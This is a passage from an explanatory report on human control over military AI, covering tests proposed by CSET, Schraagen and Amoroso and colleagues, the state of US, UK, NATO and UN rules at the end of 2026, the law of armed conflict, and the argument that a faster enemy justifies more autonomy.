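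### Scope, data and the operator's skill

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a more practical test in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025). A commander should ask whether the system has a well-defined use, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the operator and the system can do together.

On scope, CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models. No system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. On data, CSET warns that combat records are scarce, and that sensor coverage and enemy deception can skew them. It also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it.

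Under this test, permission depends on the unit and the situation as well as the software, so one headquarters could be allowed to use a tool that a neighbouring headquarters could not. Commanders would set when, where and in what context their staff may use a system. Operators involved in lethal operations would take exams, and units would renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have a "responsible AI officer", similar to a safety officer, to record mistakes and near misses.

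CSET's summary gives no minimum standard for data quality or operator skill, so a commander in a hurry could answer all three questions generously. The examinations would help only if people outside the unit set them.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen bases his idea of "bounded autonomy" on the researcher David Kaber's strict definition, in which an autonomous agent can survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. No weapon fully meets this standard, so Schraagen finds it useful to ask who sets the limits on a weapon's autonomy.

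He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Mission autonomy concerns what a system should do and under what constraints, which people decide through targeting, design and testing. Platform autonomy is the system's freedom to select and engage targets within those constraints. He would allow platform autonomy if people have properly decided the mission and its constraints.

Schraagen also draws on M. L. Cummings, who thinks a weapon aimed at a fixed, well-mapped target within the rules of engagement may need no further control. For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, she would require certification, meaning proof from rigorous tests that the system outperforms people in similar circumstances. Both doubt that an operator who must approve each shot under extreme time pressure exercises meaningful control.

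Eggert, a contributor to the same book, objects that control before activation does not show that a weapon needs no control afterwards. Schraagen replies that if a weapon chooses targets its commander did not expect, someone failed to test it properly. His reply depends heavily on testing, and he gives an example of how testing can fail. A coalition commander receives a system that another country built. Experts assure her that it passed its tests, but she does not know whether the test conditions resembled hers.

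### Meaningful human control over advice

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it to distinguish real control from a perfunctory approval. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend it to decision support. They require that the person be able to:

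- assess whether what the software claims to perceive is true,
- form a considered judgement about its recommendation,
- estimate the real effects of acting on it, and
- filter its information and advice.

They adapted this from the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants people to be able to assess whether a weapon's operation is confined to legitimate military targets, and to intervene. It also wants limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates.

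Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity. Inherent scarcity comes from events, such as the launch of a nuclear missile that will arrive in less than 30 minutes. Induced scarcity comes from superiors, and a commander can end it with an order. For example, an anonymous source in the Israeli military's targeting division told +972 magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

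AI may give leaders less extra time after a nuclear warning than some people hope. Amoroso and colleagues expect checking the AI's answer to use up much of the time saved, because the software's reasoning is opaque and it can make mistakes that no person would. Suppose AI processes the sensor data in one minute instead of the six that analysts need. If leaders then spend four minutes longer checking its answer than they would have spent on the analysts', they gain only one minute, and with six extra minutes of checking they lose one. Amoroso and colleagues give no measured times, so the size of the effect is unknown.

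Alarms from even a highly accurate system would need checking. Suppose a system assesses the sky once a minute and wrongly reports an attack in one assessment out of a million. It will raise a false alarm about once every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, more than 99 per cent of its alarms will be false.

### Four decisions

The table applies the tests to four decisions. Most of the entries are inferences from the researchers' criteria, not verdicts they published.

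| Could a machine decide? | Goldfarb and Lindsay | CSET | Schraagen | Amoroso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept an incoming missile | Yes, if the sensors can tell it from an aircraft | Yes, at set times and places, with qualified crews | Yes, within tested limits | Only if people confine it to military targets beforehand and can intervene |
| Rank supply requests | Yes, once the commander has set priorities | Yes, if the units' reports are reliable | Yes | Yes, if staff can check and change the ranking |
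| Nominate a person as a target | No, it can only predict | Only as a narrow aid for qualified staff | Possibly, after certification | Only as advice that a reviewer can verify |
| Choose whether to escalate | No | No | No | No |

Ranking supply requests is the easiest decision to hand over, because staff usually have time to check the list and a unit that receives too little fuel will complain. The commander still has to decide whether ammunition comes before medical supplies, because that is a value judgement. The data may become less accurate once units learn that exaggerated requests rank higher.

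Under each of the tests, people should keep decisions about escalation. There is very little data on wars between nuclear powers, the opponent is trying to mislead, and members of a government may disagree about what they would sacrifice. But a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a machine's report of incoming missiles has little left to decide, even if the decision is formally theirs.

The tests give different results for missile defence because they require control at different times. A crew with seconds to act can't verify how the software has interpreted its sensor data, so missile defence fails the test for decision support. It could still pass the ICRC's test for weapons, because a commander can set limits in advance. However, such limits did not prevent the F-18 from being shot down in 2003.

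The two standards conflict most sharply over nominating people as targets. Suppose tests show that software identifies enemy fighters correctly 95 per cent of the time and analysts manage 90 per cent. Cummings's standard, which minimises errors over the whole list, would favour the software because it wrongly names 50 people in 1,000 instead of 100. Amoroso and colleagues require a reason for each name that somebody can examine, so they would still reject the software if a reviewer had no way to tell which 50 names were wrong.

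In practice the software would probably struggle to pass either test. Certification requires cases with known answers, and armies rarely have a reliable record of who belonged to a hidden armed group. A test that compares the software's output with analysts' earlier labels measures agreement with the analysts, even where they were wrong.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still lacks a clear definition.

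On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The revision was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. No new version seems to have come out since the September deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Software that only proposes targets to a person appears to fall outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which would close much of this gap. NSPM-11 also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which could cover decision-support software. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 holds commanders at every level personally accountable, but that clause covers censorship, ideological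 bias and unauthorised surveillance, not mistaken strikes.

Congress has considered broader rules in the defence authorisation bill for 2027. The Senate committee's version covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and assess whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

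The Senate version would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill proposed by Senator Gillibrand would, and it might not keep AI out of the warning systems a president would rely on. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

None of this was law by 17 November 2026. The House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, the Senate had not taken up its own, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027.

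Elsewhere, the rules on decision support are mostly general. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) counts the United Kingdom among the states with policies on responsible AI. Such policies typically call for systems that are traceable, explainable and governable. They can apply to planning software as well as to weapons, but they do not specify how many minutes a reviewer needs. The questions that legal and policy advisers answer under British targeting doctrine apply whether a person or a program proposed the target.

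NATO has an official definition of autonomy but, as Schraagen notes, not of an autonomous weapon system. In 2025, NATO's research organisation published a technical report on designing AI-based systems for meaningful human control, but it does not bind member states.

China publicly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Hepworth and colleagues call its criteria for what counts as such a weapon technologically and logically implausible. A ban on weapons that hardly anyone could build would not restrict existing ones.

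A United Nations group of government experts has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the new wording, the control required can differ depending on whether the target is a missile or a person, but each government can also decide what its context requires. The group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that states have no agreed definition of these weapons.

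| Rule or position | Standing in November 2026 | Covers weapons | Covers decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force, revision overdue | Yes | Apparently not, if a person selects the target |
| Senate defence bill | Not law | Yes | Yes, in part |
| National policies on responsible AI | Policy | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| China's 2018 position | Diplomatic position | A very narrow class | No |
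| UN expert group | Negotiation | Yes | No |
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes | Yes, when the advice leads to an attack |

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Under the rule of distinction, the person who approves an attack may not direct it at civilians. Under proportionality, she may not go ahead if she expects civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, she must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit the harm.

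What is feasible depends partly on time, so the difference between inherent and induced scarcity matters legally too. A crew facing a missile can check very little, but when an officer has 20 seconds because her headquarters wants more targets, the headquarters could have given her longer.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported Israeli use of Lavender and similar systems breached the rule of precautions. They also argue that accepting an error rate of about 10 per cent makes hitting unlawful targets virtually certain, which could make individuals liable for war crimes. The first conclusion is strong if the anonymous officers' accounts are accurate, which the Israeli military disputes. The second needs more evidence, because the error rate is for a list of names, while the law applies to each attack and any check made before it.

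Responsibility is hard to assign when the person who approved a strike could not check the AI's advice. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who sincerely believed a wrong recommendation may have had neither. The superior who set the pace of approvals never saw the target, the analyst who left a record out of date did not order a strike, and the company that supplied the system may have promised nothing about the data. The state is still responsible for what its forces did, but perhaps no individual did enough to be guilty of a crime.

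The Pentagon holds that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", as an official put it in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This establishes who is accountable, but it gives the operator no extra time or evidence. It may even discourage her from objecting, since, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, someone who wrongly overrides a machine takes the blame personally, while someone who follows it can blame the machine.

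It would be fairer to place more of the responsibility on those who control the conditions. For example, the commander decides how many nominations each reviewer handles, and the reviewer can't change that number. Cummings similarly wants industry and the services that buy weapons to be responsible for proving them safe. Records of the kind the Senate bill requires would help investigators see who had which information, and when.

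Lawyers disagree about whether a state may plead self-defence if it believed in good faith, but wrongly, that it was under attack. They have discussed this mostly in connection with cyberattacks. The question is harder for nuclear warnings, where a mistaken response would usually do far more damage.

### The argument from a faster enemy

Many officers worry that strict human control would lose a war against an enemy that does not impose it. The Pentagon adopted a version of this argument in an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon expects systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also writes in the doctrine that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".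 It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Hepworth and colleagues object more moderately to meaningful human control. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, which sacrifices the machines' advantages. They propose "meaningful human command", which applies mission command to machines and is close to Schraagen's bounded autonomy. They also judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

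Speed helps only if the decision is right. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 90 are correct. A force that strikes immediately hits 90 correct targets and ten wrong ones. If the force checks first, a fifth of the targets move away, and it catches 70 per cent of the errors among the rest. It then hits 72 correct targets and two or three wrong ones. Striking immediately therefore hits 18 more correct targets but also about eight more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong hit does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

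With incoming missiles, the same calculation favours speed much more. If every missile gets through while the crew checks, firing at once gives 90 correct interceptions and 10 mistakes, while checking first gives no interceptions. Firing at once is then better unless a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as an interception does good. A mistake could do that much harm if it brings down an airliner and the intercepted missiles would have landed in empty fields.

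The argument for handing decisions to AI because the enemy is faster is therefore strongest where the enemy controls the timing and delay is fatal. It is much weaker where staff have had years to prepare a list of buildings, as they had before the strike on Minab. It is also weak where deciding takes up little of the total time, which was Brehmer's objection to judging command by its speed.

An army that slows down takes a risk if its opponent doesn't. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty covering military AI beyond weapons, but consider the prospects poor while relations between the major powers are deteriorating. As a second-best option, they suggest writing the requirements for human control into national doctrine and legal manuals, which a government can do without waiting for its rivals.
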